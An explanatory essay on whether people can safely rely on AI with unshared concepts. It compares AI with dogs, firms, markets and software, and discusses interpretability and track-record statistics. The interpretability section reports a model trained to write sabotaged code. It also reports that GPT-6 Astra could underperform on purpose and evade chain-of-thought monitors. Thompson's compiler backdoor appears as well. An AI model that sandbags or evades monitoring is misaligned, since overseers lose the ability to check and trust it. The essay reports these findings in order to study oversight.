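# Can we trust AI whose concepts differ from ours? The comparison with animals, institutions and software

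## What the argument says and who makes it

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from vast quantities of text, and even their makers can only partly read their internal states. Whether people can safely depend on such systems is one of the main questions of AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI from doing harm. A common answer is that people have long depended on things they do not understand. Shepherds rely on dogs without knowing how the dogs see a hillside, banks run on software that few of their employees could fully explain, and nobody can survey a whole market. If people can depend on these, perhaps they can also depend on AI whose concepts differ from theirs.

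The answer is persuasive but has a gap. To find it, we need to be clear about what it means to share a concept and to rely on something.

### Shared and unshared concepts

An internal representation is a state inside an agent or system that stands for something in the world and guides what the agent does. A concept is a way of grouping cases as the same kind of thing, and it shows in how an agent treats new cases. If a dog that has learned to stop at kerbs also stops at the edge of a swimming pool, its grouping is close to its owner's idea of a place where one could fall. If it walks into the water, it has learned something narrower, perhaps about grey stone edges. The two groupings would produce the same behaviour on every ordinary street.

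Representational alignment is the degree to which two agents' internal representations group and relate things in the same way. Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Getting aligned on representational alignment*, reviewed work on it from cognitive science, neuroscience and machine learning. Researchers often measure it by comparing similarity judgments. *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning* (2023) illustrates this with two agents, Alice and Bob, who rate how alike each pair in the same set of items is. Ten items make 45 pairs, so each agent gives 45 ratings, and the correlation between the two lists can serve as the score. If Alice rates the dolphin as more like the cow than the shark, and Bob does the reverse, the score drops.

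The method compares relations among items, so it works even when the two agents have nothing in common internally. Muttenthaler and colleagues describe a 2018 study in which Peterson and colleagues compared people's similarity judgments of images with numbers computed from the last layer of image-recognition networks and found significant correlations. Alignment between people also comes in degrees. Locke wondered whether one could find out that two people see colours differently, and developmental psychologists still ask whether a child's concepts translate into an adult's.

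Closer alignment with human representations does not reliably bring better behaviour. Image models that recognise objects better often match human similarity judgments worse, according to studies that Muttenthaler and colleagues cite. *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning* predicted a U-shaped pattern when models learn a new task from a handful of examples. Models whose representations are very close to or very far from human ones do well, and those in the middle do worse. A system with representations quite unlike ours can therefore be good at its job, which gives some support to the comparison with dogs and markets. The support is limited because these tests count correct answers on image tasks, and a dog that stops at every kerb in town would also get full marks on a test that counted correct stops.

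Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), by contrast, argue in *Concept Alignment* that people and AI systems must align their concepts before anyone can try to give AI human values. *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (2023) supports this with experiments on methods ranging from classical learning algorithms to large language models. Agents with more human-like representations learned human values faster and more safely, and generalised better to new examples. This does not directly contradict the comparison, because Rane and colleagues make a claim about what aligning values requires, and a farmer can work an ox that has no human values. The two positions conflict only if relying safely on advanced AI requires it to have human values, as it might once a system has to decide on its own what its owner would have wanted.

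### Reliance and trust

People who ask whether they can trust AI usually treat trust and reliance as the same thing. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier argued that trusting others means relying on their good will. Without trust, we can still rely on other people's habits, their fear, or motives that have nothing to do with us. Her example is a shop where somebody has poisoned the food. Customers may have no choice but to keep buying there, and they now count on fear of the new security guards to deter poisoners. Kant's neighbours, who set their day by his regular habits, relied on him in an even weaker sense. If he had slept in one morning, he would have disappointed them, but he would not have let them down.

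Later philosophers have mostly kept the distinction but disagreed about the role of good will. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* summarizes the objections: people trust strangers without presuming any good will, and a confidence trickster relies on his victim's good will without trusting her. It adds that past some point, the more one monitors and constrains another person, the less one trusts them. Broken trust is not always betrayal, though many philosophers have read Baier as saying it is. *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* gives the example of a climber whose partner drops the rope. The falling climber does not feel betrayed, though the partner has failed them.

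Reliance is acting on the expectation that something will behave in a certain way, whatever its reasons. Trust is reliance on an agent that could let us down and that we could blame for it. Whether an AI system can be trusted in this sense remains an open question. Viehoff (2023) contrasts the way people readily speak of trusting artificial agents with the leading philosophical accounts, which are modeled on trust between persons. Ferrario (2025) found it disheartening that the debate was still going on at the end of 2025. The comparison with animals and markets doesn't depend on the answer, because many people rely on markets even though nobody blames a market.

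Relying on an AI has its own risk, however. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of how people choose among AI advisers, cites a finding that people who agree with an AI's conclusion may look less closely at its reasoning. As with the dog on the ordinary street, when two ways of grouping cases give the same verdict, the agreement hides the difference, and the person relying on the verdict has little reason to look for it.

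The rest of the argument depends on the idea of a safeguard, which Baier's shop example illustrates. The guards keep the customers tolerably safe. The poisoner knows what poison is as well as the customers do, but that shared concept doesn't protect them, and neither does insight into the poisoner's mind. A safeguard here is a feature of a situation, other than shared or inspected concepts, that keeps reliance safe.

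### The argument in five steps

Set out in full, the argument from familiar cases runs as follows.

1. People rely on working animals, corporations, markets and complex software.
2. They neither share nor inspect the internal representations of these.
3. The reliance is safe enough.
4. So sharing or inspecting internal representations is not necessary for safe reliance.
5. So people can safely rely on advanced AI without sharing or inspecting its internal representations.

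Step 4 is the claim that safe reliance does not always require sharing or inspecting representations, so one sound example is enough to establish it. If a farmer safely works an ox whose representations he neither shares nor inspects, that is such an example. A critic can object that dogs and their owners plausibly have a good deal in common, that corporations consist of people, who can explain themselves, and that engineers can read source code. Each objection weakens step 2 for one example, but to defeat step 4 the critic has to rule out every example.

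Step 5 is a forecast about a new case, and the examples alone don't support it. If people can safely rely on an ox without sharing or inspecting its concepts, then sharing or inspecting concepts isn't necessary for safe reliance. It doesn't follow that relying on anything else is safe. On a generous reading, the familiar cases support the rule that reliance is safe when there are adequate safeguards. To apply that rule to AI, one has to show that the safeguards around AI are adequate.

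Whether a safeguard is adequate depends on scale. A fence that holds an ox does not hold a bull elephant, and a safeguard that works for a firm of fifty people may fail for a system with far greater reach. However, AI does not need the same safeguards as the older cases if it has substitutes for them. For example, engineers can copy a model and run the same test on the copy a thousand times, which they cannot do with a horse.

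Step 3 is also questionable. "Safe enough" is a judgment about which harms people tolerate, and they tolerate some harms only because they can't avoid them.

### Who has drawn the comparison

None of the best-known users of the comparison asserts all five steps, and they use it for different ends. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, came nearest to asserting them all. At the AI for Good summit in Geneva on 30 May 2024, Nicholas Thompson, chief executive of *The Atlantic*, asked him about interpretability, the attempt to understand what happens inside AI models. Altman conceded that OpenAI had not solved it, and Thompson asked whether that was a reason to stop releasing more powerful models. According to the machine-made transcript of Digital Watch's *Keynote interview with Sam Altman (remote) and Nick Thompson (in-person)* (2024), Altman replied that nobody understands Thompson's brain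 neuron by neuron either, yet Thompson can follow rules and give reasons for what he thinks. He added that the behaviour of OpenAI's systems was "extremely well characterized". Inquirer's *Sam Altman admits OpenAI doesn’t understand how AI works* (2024) reports the remark about the brain in nearly the same words.

Altman said that the more people understand about what happens in these models, the better, and he counted interpretability as one part of a larger safety package. But he argued that releases need not wait for it, and he used the human brain as support. Nobody reads a colleague's neurons, but the colleague groups most things as everyone else in the office does. When she says she stopped a payment because it looked suspicious, her explanation is useful because "suspicious" covers roughly the same payments for her as for her listeners. The example can show that inspection is unnecessary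 where concepts are shared, but it does not help with an AI whose concepts differ.

Later in the same conversation, Altman said that he tries to think of AI as an "alien intelligence" and that it is a mistake to assume such systems think like humans. If he is right, the brain comparison loses its reassuring part, because the words an alien uses to explain its reasons may not match its listeners' concepts. His answer then rests on the claim that the systems' behaviour is well characterised, which is an appeal to a track record. He made that claim in 2024, about models of the GPT-4 generation.

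Animals are a better example than brains because people share fewer concepts with them. Kate Darling, a specialist in human–robot interaction at the MIT Media Lab, built her book *The New Breed* (2021) on the comparison with animals, and *AI ethicist Kate Darling* (Corbyn, 2021) extends its thesis to artificial intelligence as well as robots. Darling wanted to break the habit of comparing machines with people, which she thinks leads to stories of robot uprisings and mass replacement. She told Kozlov, in *What Our Pets Can Tell Us About Our Future With Robots*, that animals are also autonomous things that sense, make decisions and learn, and that people have experience with them. People have used animals for abilities they lacked themselves. Oxen pulled ploughs, pigeons carried mail, and the psychologist B. F. Skinner worked on having pigeons steer missiles, though the project was cancelled.

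Darling also applies the comparison to blame. Medieval courts put animals on trial, with juries and defence lawyers, and she thinks that people who want to hold an algorithm responsible are repeating that mistake. Much older laws looked for the person responsible when an ox gored a passer-by. She wants the same approach for robots, with manufacturers and trainers in place of the ox's owner, and she sees the danger as "humans exploiting humans" through machines.

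None of this is a claim that opaque animals are safe and that opaque AI will therefore be safe. In her interview for Science Friday's *Why Oxen Were The Original Robots* (2021), Darling stressed that animals and robots differ in many ways; nobody can dictate an email to an animal, for example. Her case also relied on the narrow abilities of robots at the time, which could not cope with a dropped screw on an assembly line. The comparison fits less well with AI that can do many kinds of work. In *The New Breed* (2023), a sympathetic review, Grommé, Odendaal and ten Berge add that people's history with animals is often flawed, so an ethics drawn from it may not lead anywhere desirable.

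The AI researcher Katja Grace has compared advanced AI with corporations. In *Behold the AI shoggoth*, an article for *The Economist*, the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi (2023) took up an internet joke that likens language models to a shapeless monster from H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories, and replied that such models resemble markets and bureaucracies, which are much older. Farrell (2023), in *Shoggoths amongst us*, argues that markets, bureaucracies and democracies each condense knowledge that no one person could hold. Markets condense it into prices (a point he takes from the economist Friedrich Hayek), bureaucracies into official categories and democracies into opinion polls. Language models do something similar with text.

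In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, Farrell and Shalizi use the term "coarse-grainings" for simplified representations that keep some features of a complex thing and discard the rest. Language models also use coarse-grainings internally, and Farrell and Shalizi write that some of these may be unrelated to any human concept. This is step 2 of the argument, though they do not want to reach step 5. They want to replace the fear of a machine uprising with the study of how language models affect offices, states and markets, and they deny that large models are becoming self-motivated agents. Farrell had already written that neither the older systems nor language models can make choices on their own behalf.

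They also don't think the older systems are safe. Their essay describes the grain trade of nineteenth-century Chicago, where a crude grading scheme let buyers purchase wheat without looking at it and let the owners of grain elevators mix good wheat with poor, at the farmers' expense. It also describes Maoist China, where the central authorities took crops on the basis of exaggerated provincial harvest statistics that they could not check, and more than 30 million people starved. Farrell sums up markets and bureaucracies as terrifying but necessary for modern life, which is hard to reconcile with calling them "safe enough". People's reliance on markets and states doesn't show that they found them safe, because most people never had a way to opt out.

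### What "advanced AI" adds

Farrell and Shalizi write about language models as a way of processing information, but the argument's conclusion is about advanced AI, which here means AI agents. These are systems, usually built around a language model, that plan and act for hours or longer on an assigned task, with wide access to files, accounts and networks. Calling them agents doesn't imply that they have wishes or motives. Someone who accepts that language models want nothing can still ask what happens when one takes several hundred steps in a row without supervision.

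According to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering would like staff there to ask AI agents whether a planned action fits the principles of the US defense strategy. Such a check consists almost entirely of applying concepts to new cases. Whether the agent counts a planned exercise as "deterrence" or "escalation" depends on how it groups exercises, and an agent that classifies every familiar exercise as a general would may still classify a new one differently.

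Whether step 5 holds for such an agent depends on the safeguards. The familiar cases suggest six: partial inspection, a track record, selection over generations, limited power, repeated dealings that reward cooperation, and legal responsibility. Power here means the harm or change an agent is in a position to cause, however clever it is.

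## How much people see inside animals, firms, markets and software

The second step of the argument is that people neither share nor inspect the internal representations of the animals, firms, markets and programs they rely on. These are separate claims, and one can be true when the other is false. For example, an engineer can read every line of a program that sorts its data in a way no person would.

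### Dogs

A shepherd directs a sheepdog with a few calls or whistles. In Britain, "come-bye" traditionally sends the dog clockwise around the flock and "away" sends it anticlockwise. These calls form an interface, a small set of signals through which people deal with a system whose inner workings they do not understand. The shepherd needs the dog to circle the right way when she calls, but she doesn't need to know how the flock looks or smells to the dog.

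A dog's owner knows more about it than how it responds to calls. Dogs and people inherited much of the biology behind hunger, pain and fear from common mammalian ancestors, so an owner who watches a dog back away from a hot stove has a fair idea of what it is avoiding. Domestication has probably increased what they have in common by favouring dogs that pay attention to people. An owner therefore shares part of a dog's view of the world and can often read its mood, though she cannot inspect how it groups things.

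van der Zee, Zulch and Mills (2012), in *Word Generalization by a Dog (Canis familiaris)*, looked for the point where the overlap ends in the case of words. They started from a 1988 experiment in which Landau, Smith and Jones showed small children and adults an unfamiliar U-shaped object and called it a "dax". When the experimenters asked which of two other objects was also a dax, both age groups went by shape. An object with the same shape and a different size or texture still counted. Psychologists call this the shape bias, and it plays a part in how a child who has learned "cup" from one cup extends the word to others.

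The dog in the study was Gable, a five-year-old Border Collie whose owner said he knew the names of 54 toys. He fetched 43 of them correctly when asked for them one at a time from sets of ten. His owner then spent about ten minutes teaching him the word "dax" for a new object, a furry, light blue piece of foam 7.6 cm wide. In the test he had to fetch the dax from pairs of foam objects. Some were two or four times as wide as the original, some were covered in smooth or rough cloth, and some had a different outline. Four months later Gable took the dax home for 39 days of daily practice, and the experimenters then repeated the test. For each feature, the table gives the number of trials in which he chose the object that matched the dax, out of those in which the two objects differed on that feature. A dog that guessed would score about half.

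| Feature matching the dax | After 10 minutes' practice | After 39 days' practice |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 10 of 10 | 3 of 12 |
| Texture | 2 of 8 | 8 of 10 |
| Shape | 1 of 8 | 5 of 10 |

Gable first chose objects by size and later tended to choose by texture, but he never showed a preference for shape. Another experiment used a larger object, with variants both smaller and bigger than it. He chose the matching size in 13 of 18 trials, which makes it unlikely that he simply preferred small objects, although he also tended to go to the right-hand side. Van der Zee and colleagues suggest that dogs may differ from humans because they pick things up with their teeth, so bite size and feel may matter more to them than outline.

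These results come from one dog and a small number of trials, and the texture result (p = .055) just misses the usual threshold for significance. *ASD-similar social behaviour scores affect stimulus generalization in family dogs* tested a group of pet dogs and found that they coped better with a change of size than with a change of texture or colour. That agrees with Gable's results after 39 days but not after ten minutes, so it is unsettled which feature dogs in general rely on. The sounder result is that a dog with a good vocabulary extended a new word in a way that people do not.

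Gable had played the fetching game for about three years, but it could not have exposed this difference because each name belonged to one toy. More practice would not have helped his owner notice it either. After the 39 days, he picked the dax out from among his toys six times out of six, even though the feature he used to extend the word had apparently changed. The interface worked in familiar cases, but Gable's use of a word differed from its human meaning as soon as the experimenters introduced a new kind of object.

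Animals sometimes learn a category that matches ours on new cases too. In *Animals can assign novel odours to a known category*, dogs learned to sort smells into fire accelerants and other substances, and the three that completed the final test made the same distinction among smells they had not met in training. Success on the training cases does not show whether an animal will sort new cases as we would.

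### Corporations

A large firm acts on more information than any of its employees has, but it is made up of people who share our concepts. When an auditor asks a clerk why she approved an invoice, the clerk answers in concepts that the auditor already has. Firms also rely on memos, minutes and accounts that employees write for other people to understand, so an outsider who gets hold of these can read them.

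The American tobacco industry shows how much outsiders can learn from a firm's internal documents and how long it can take to get them. Smokers' lawsuits in the 1980s brought out about 1.7 million pages of company documents, according to *The Role of the Once-confidential Industry Documents* (Walburn, 1999). A 1994 leak of only about 4,000 pages from the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson had a far greater effect. *Looking through a keyhole at the tobacco industry* (1995), which introduced a series of articles on the leaked papers in a leading medical journal, describes how the industry tried to avoid liability, what it understood about nicotine addiction, and how it manipulated research on smoking. Jeffrey Wigand, Brown & Williamson's former head of research, also came forward as a whistleblower.

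The tobacco companies had tried to prevent this. The Christian Science Monitor's *Once-Secret Files May Torch Tobacco Defense* quotes a 1979 memo in which a Brown & Williamson lawyer discussed how to give scientific reports some protection against discovery, the stage of a lawsuit at which each side must hand over relevant documents. Minnesota settled its case against the industry in 1998, and the settlement required the companies to place their documents in two depositories, according to the UCSF Industry Documents Library. Hirschhorn's *The Tobacco Industry Documents* gives the total as six million documents and over 35 million pages.

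Outsiders needed lawsuits, a leak and a settlement to see inside the tobacco companies, and people kept smoking in the meantime. But once outsiders had the documents, they already understood what the companies meant by "addiction". Inspecting firms is slow and partial, and the firms often don't welcome it, but it relies throughout on concepts that inspectors and firms share.

A defender of the comparison can argue that a firm is more than its members, because it may act on a sales target or risk score that none of them would have chosen to describe the world. Buyers in Chicago, for example, acted on the crude wheat grades that Farrell and Shalizi discuss. Large organisations can go wrong this way, but somebody wrote the definition of each grade, and an investigator can look it up or question the people who apply it.

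The tobacco case is also a reason not to rely too heavily on shared concepts. The executives understood illness and addiction much as their customers did, but this did not protect the customers. Shared concepts did not protect the shoppers in Baier's example from the poisoner either.

### Markets

Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) is the classic account of how people use a market they cannot see as a whole. In his example, a new use for tin appears somewhere in the world, or a source of tin is lost. Either way, tin becomes scarcer and its price rises. A canning firm on the other side of the world sees the higher price and uses less tin, perhaps by switching to another material. That raises demand for the substitute, whose price rises too, and the adjustment spreads to people who have never thought about tin. Marginal Revolution University's *Hayek on the Use of Knowledge in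 Society* explains that tin users don't need the details of the disruption and only need to know that tin costs more.

Hayek was arguing against central planning. His teacher Ludwig von Mises had also stressed that socialism gave people too little incentive to work well. According to Econlib, Hayek went further and argued that even planners with perfectly motivated workers could not collect the information that prices condense. His claim was about using scattered knowledge efficiently, and he wasn't trying to show that markets are safe.

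A price is a single number that doesn't show why it changed. Hayek thought it significant that buyers don't need to know whether a new use or a lost mine has made tin scarce, and he was right about the decision to use less tin this week. Other decisions do depend on the cause. A canner thinking of rebuilding his factory to use aluminium would want to know whether the mine has flooded for a month or closed for good. The price can also give users reason to economise when tin is not scarce. This happened in the early 1980s, when the International Tin Council, a body set up by governments to stabilise the market, was buying tin to hold its price up. In October 1985 the Council ran out of money, and the London Metal Exchange suspended trading in the metal.

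People can often find out something about why a market price moved, because traders have reasons for their trades and journalists report on things that affect supply, such as mines. But nobody can inspect the whole process that produced the price. Of the familiar cases, markets are the purest example of relying on a result without seeing how it came about. How reliable a price is depends on what it is used for.

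### Software

Programmers write software as source code, which a machine can translate into instructions and other programmers can read. They give its parts names such as "balance" or "due date", and they may write a specification, a statement of what the program must do for each kind of input. Even in a large bank's systems, someone once intended each part to do something, and another person can usually still open the file and work out what that was.

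For a few programs, engineers have gone much further and proved mathematically that the code does what the specification requires, which is called formal verification. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues reported such a proof for seL4, a kernel, which is the core of an operating system and controls what every other program may access. The proof covered about 8,700 lines of code, and a computer checked each step. It assumed that the hardware worked and that the compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, made no mistakes. Xavier Leroy's CompCert addresses the second kind of assumption because it is a compiler with a machine-checked proof that the instructions it produces behave as the source code specifies.

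In 2011, Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah fed randomly generated programs to a range of compilers and found errors in every one. In CompCert, they found errors only in parts that its proof didn't cover. A proof also cannot show that the specification is correct. If a bank specifies the wrong rule for charging interest, a verified program will apply that rule every time.

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, showed in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* that reading source code may not reveal what a program does. He described how to alter a compiler so that, whenever it translated the program that checks users' passwords, it added a secret password of his own. Anyone reading the compiler's source code would notice this, so he made a second alteration that caused the compiler to recognise its own source code and insert both alterations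 into any new version of itself. He could then delete them from the source code, and every later compiler built with the altered one would still contain them. He concluded that "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself."

David Wheeler later worked out how to check a suspect compiler by rebuilding it from its source code using a second, unrelated compiler and comparing the result with the original, bit by bit. The check works because there is human-written source code to compare the machine's version against.

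### Which of these cases fit

The claim that people neither share nor inspect the inner workings of what they rely on does not fit corporations or ordinary software. It seems to fit them because "people" could mean either the individual user or anyone at all. A bank's customer does not read its code or audit its accounts, but she relies on programmers and auditors who do. The tin market fits the claim best, and the dog fits it in part, since its owner shares some of its concerns but none of its rules for applying a word to new things.

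The canner who buys less tin is probably the one sound example that step 4 needs, but it is a modest one, because he reads one number and responds to it in one way. Gable's task is similarly simple. He brings back a piece of foam, and his owner can see at once if it is the wrong one. Advanced AI agents, which can read contracts, write code and act on general instructions, are more like firms and complex software, whose inner workings people examine a great deal. We therefore have to ask whether anyone can examine AI the way auditors examine firms and programmers examine software.

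### What can be read in a neural network

In some respects, people can see inside a language model better than inside an animal or a firm. A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights, which training adjusts step by step. Its developers can read every weight. They can also record each intermediate value as the model runs, change one and run it again. Neither dog trainers nor courts hearing cases against tobacco companies have had this kind of access.

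People can see the numbers in a trained network but don't know what they mean. The network is rather like Thompson's compiler after he deleted the tricks from its source code, except that the network's weights never had source code. Nobody wrote down what a given weight is for, so there is no text to compare it with. Interpretability researchers try to work out the meanings after training.

One of the more ambitious attempts is *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which researchers at the AI company Anthropic published in July 2026. As a model processes text, it builds up a long list of numbers, an activation, at each word and at each of its successive stages, or layers. The researchers asked how a small change in the activation at a middle layer would alter what the model was disposed to say, either at once or later on. For each layer ℓ they averaged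 this effect over a thousand sample texts:

J_ℓ = E[ ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t ]

Here h_ℓ,t is the activation at layer ℓ and position t in the text, h_final,t′ is the activation at the last layer and the same or a later position t′, and E is the average over positions and texts. Multiplying an activation by J_ℓ and converting the result with the table the model uses to choose words gives a ranked list of words. The researchers call this method the Jacobian lens. Averaging separates what an activation generally makes the model more likely to say from what happens to follow in one text.

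In an example from Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), the model had to complete a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The word "spider" was in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it appeared in the lens partway through the processing. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model answered 6 instead of 8. In another test, they replaced the pattern for "France" with the one for "China" and asked for the capital, language, continent and currency. All four answers changed to those for China.

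This is better evidence than a list of plausible words would be, because the "China" pattern functioned as the human concept would across four different questions. Anthropic was studying its own models, but Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, independently reproduced some of the findings on a model with publicly available weights.

However, the patterns the lens picks out hold only a few dozen concepts at a time and account for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity, according to Anthropic. When the researchers removed these patterns, the model still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but it lost almost all its ability to reason in several steps. In a test with a Spanish passage, they replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked, the model then named the language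 as French, but it still continued the passage in good Spanish, so whatever it used to write Spanish lay outside these patterns.

Another limit of the lens is that it describes internal states with single words from the model's vocabulary. People made up those words, so the lens will work best where a model's concept matches one that people have already named. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* acknowledges that many concepts have no single-word name, that the lens doesn't show how concepts combine, and that some readouts make no sense to a human reader. Those readouts could be noise, or they could reflect concepts that differ from ours.

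Even so, the method can catch things an outsider would miss. Anthropic trained one model to write subtly sabotaged code. On ordinary programming requests, where the model's answers looked unremarkable, the lens showed words such as "secretly" and "fraud" as the answer began. The researchers do not claim that monitoring these patterns would be enough. A harmful habit that training had made automatic might bypass these patterns, as writing Spanish did.

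Developers have a second and simpler source, the chain of thought, which is the text a model writes to itself while working on a problem. It is the closest equivalent to a company's memos. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (3 September 2026) reported that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what appeared in its chain of thought and was less likely to put incriminating information there. When testers instructed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without being detected, and it could sometimes carry out sabotage that OpenAI's internal monitors missed.

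The evidence comes largely from tests in which Astra was told to evade monitoring. OpenAI says that in its other tests Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol, and it found no sign that Astra was hiding messages in innocent-looking text. So the result concerns what a monitor could miss and does not show that Astra conceals things in ordinary use. But a company's memos are most useful to an investigator when their writers did not expect an investigator to read them, and a chain of thought similarly loses some of its value if the model can shape it to suit its readers. OpenAI concluded that it needs ways to audit models beyond reading the chain of thought.

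Design choices could further reduce the value of reading a model's chain of thought. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses a "looped" architecture, in which a model can pass its internal state through the same layers several times. Several safety experts told the magazine that they worried mainly about the precedent, since other companies might extend the technique until people could no longer read any of the reasoning steps. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, urged Astra's developer to lead work on an industry-wide standard for keeping chains of thought readable.

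### Whether models group things as people do

Even if people can understand only part of what happens inside a model, they can still test it as van der Zee and colleagues tested Gable, with cases on which two groupings would give different answers. *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) describes such a test for image models. A person or a model sees three pictures and picks the odd one out. Given a fox, a starfish and a cat, most people choose the starfish. Most of the models chose the cat, because they gave more weight to surface features such as texture and background colour.

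The research behind the example is *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024), which appeared in *Nature* in November 2025. For pictures drawn from broadly different categories, the models matched the majority human choice in 36 to 57 per cent of cases, compared with 33 per cent for guessing and about 62 per cent for agreement between people. Several of the same models scored above 80 per cent on the boundaries of a single category. A model could recognise lizards very well and still store them close to plants and fruit, which often have similar colours and backgrounds.

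The researchers then changed the grouping. They trained one model to imitate human judgments, used it to produce millions more, and adjusted other models to match them. Agreement on the broad categories rose to between 66 and 69 per cent. The adjusted models also recognised new kinds of object from a single example more accurately in 32 of 40 comparisons, and they coped better with images chosen to mislead them. These gains came on image tasks, and the U-shaped pattern in earlier work suggests that closer alignment does not always bring them. Still, the comparison with animals favours AI here, because no dog trainer can rearrange an animal's categories wholesale.

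*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar test of reasoning models, using puzzles. The solver sees a few small coloured grids before and after a change, and must infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. Each puzzle was built around a simple idea such as "inside and outside" or "top and bottom". The researchers asked for the rule in words as well as the answer, and compared three models with people who had solved the same puzzles.

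OpenAI's o3 gave the right grid in about 76 per cent of the 480 puzzles, compared with 73 per cent for people. But about 27 per cent of o3's right answers came with a rule that was wrong or missed the intended idea, compared with about 7 per cent of people's. In one puzzle the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed sorting the shapes by size, breaking ties by the number that represented each colour, and removing the first two. That rule worked for every example the model had seen but gave the wrong result on the new grid.

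The comparison has weaknesses, some of which favour the models. People saw pictures, while the models in this part of the study received grids of numbers, which encourages rules about numbers. The researchers had no rules from people who answered wrongly and could not classify about a fifth of the rules from the other participants. When given pictures, o3 stated the intended rule in 40 per cent of puzzles but produced the right grid in only 29 per cent, reversing the gap seen with numbers. All three models date from 2025.

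Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, studied the same question in newer models and examined their internal states. They generated 1,600 puzzles around the same 16 ideas, and an independent annotator could identify the intended idea in nearly 97 per cent of them. The models' internal representations mostly grouped the puzzles by the operation required, such as recolouring, removing or moving an object. Two puzzles about "inside and outside" could end up far apart if one involved recolouring and the other removal. This grouping is stable and differs from the one the designers had in mind, but "recolour" and "remove" are human concepts too, and a person asked to sort the puzzles might well have used them.

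The mismatch looks larger for abstract ideas. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) compared the kinds of association that people and 21 language models draw on for abstract concepts. People's patterns correlated with one another at about 0.91, but the best models' patterns correlated with people's at only about 0.33. The models differed from people in similar ways, and larger and generally stronger models were not reliably closer to people. Work on other kinds of meaning finds more overlap. *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026) reports a partial match with how human brains organise meaning. It also cites evidence that models are weakest on the features of concepts that people learn through their senses and movements, and that training on images as well as text brings models closer to people.

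## What a record of good behaviour can show

People can predict a system's behaviour from its track record of successes and failures without knowing how it groups things. An office manager who has watched an AI agent file 3,000 invoices correctly can expect it to file the next one correctly, whatever its concept of an invoice is. Altman's answer in Geneva relied on this kind of evidence. The strength of the evidence depends on the length of the record and on whether the next invoice resembles the earlier ones.

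### The 3/n rule

Suppose that a system fails with the same probability p on every task, and that the outcome of one task has no effect on another. The chance that it completes one task is 1 − p, so the chance that it completes n tasks without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Testers who have seen no failures want to know which values of p they can rule out. By convention, they reject any value that would produce such a clean run less than 5 per cent of the time. The boundary is the value for which

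(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so np is about 3 and

p ≈ 3/n

For the 3,000 invoices, the boundary is 3/3,000, or one failure in a thousand. An agent that failed on average once in a thousand tasks would complete 3,000 without a failure with probability 0.999^3000, which is just under 5 per cent. The manager can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below one in a thousand, meaning that an agent with a higher failure rate would have passed her test less than one time in twenty. The probability that this agent's failure rate is that low also depends on what she had reason to believe before the test, so it need not be 95 per cent.

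The rule applies to independent trials, and a record may contain fewer of these than it seems to. Suppose the 3,000 invoices came from 30 suppliers, and the agent reads each supplier's layout either correctly every time or wrongly every time. The manager then has about 30 trials, and the rule excludes only failure rates above roughly 10 per cent for a new supplier. To know which count is right, she would need some idea of which invoices the agent treats as the same kind, but the track record was supposed to make that knowledge unnecessary.

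### Software that must almost never fail

Engineers ran into the limits of testing when aircraft began to depend on software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA calculated how long it would take to test a flight system that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for about ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years, between failures. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would still wait about 114 years for the first failure, and one failure is too few for a firm estimate. Butler and Finelli noted that budgets rarely allowed more than ten copies.

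Programmers also repair the faults they find, so Butler and Finelli used data from an earlier experiment to project future improvement. One program failed on 98 per cent of inputs after its first repair and on fewer than one in a thousand after its sixth. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required reliability, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

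Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* why testing and repair improve a program's reliability more and more slowly. Testers first find the faults that show up often, and the remaining ones each appear more rarely. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and the only way to be confident that it hasn't is to run the repaired program for a long time.

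They also offer another way to read a clean record. Someone who starts with no opinion about a program's failure rate, and sees it run for t₀ hours without failing, should put the chance of another t hours without failure at

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If a program has run without failing, an observer with no prior opinion of its reliability should give it an even chance of running as long again without failure, and a one in ten chance of running nine times as long again. To give a system even odds of running for another billion hours, that observer would need to have already watched it run for a billion hours. Engineers can reach such a conclusion sooner only if they had good reasons for confidence before the test began. If the target is a million hours and they have tested for only a thousand, nearly all their confidence has to come from those earlier reasons.

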